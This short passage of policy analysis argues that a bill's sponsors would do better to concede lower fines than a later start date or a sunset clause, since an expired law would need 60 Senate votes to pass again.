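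The sponsors would probably have to give something up to pass the law. Evidence from other rules suggests they should be more willing to accept lower fines than a later start or an expiry date for the whole statute. A later Congress can raise the fines while the law is in force, but if the law has expired, its supporters have to find 60 senators again.
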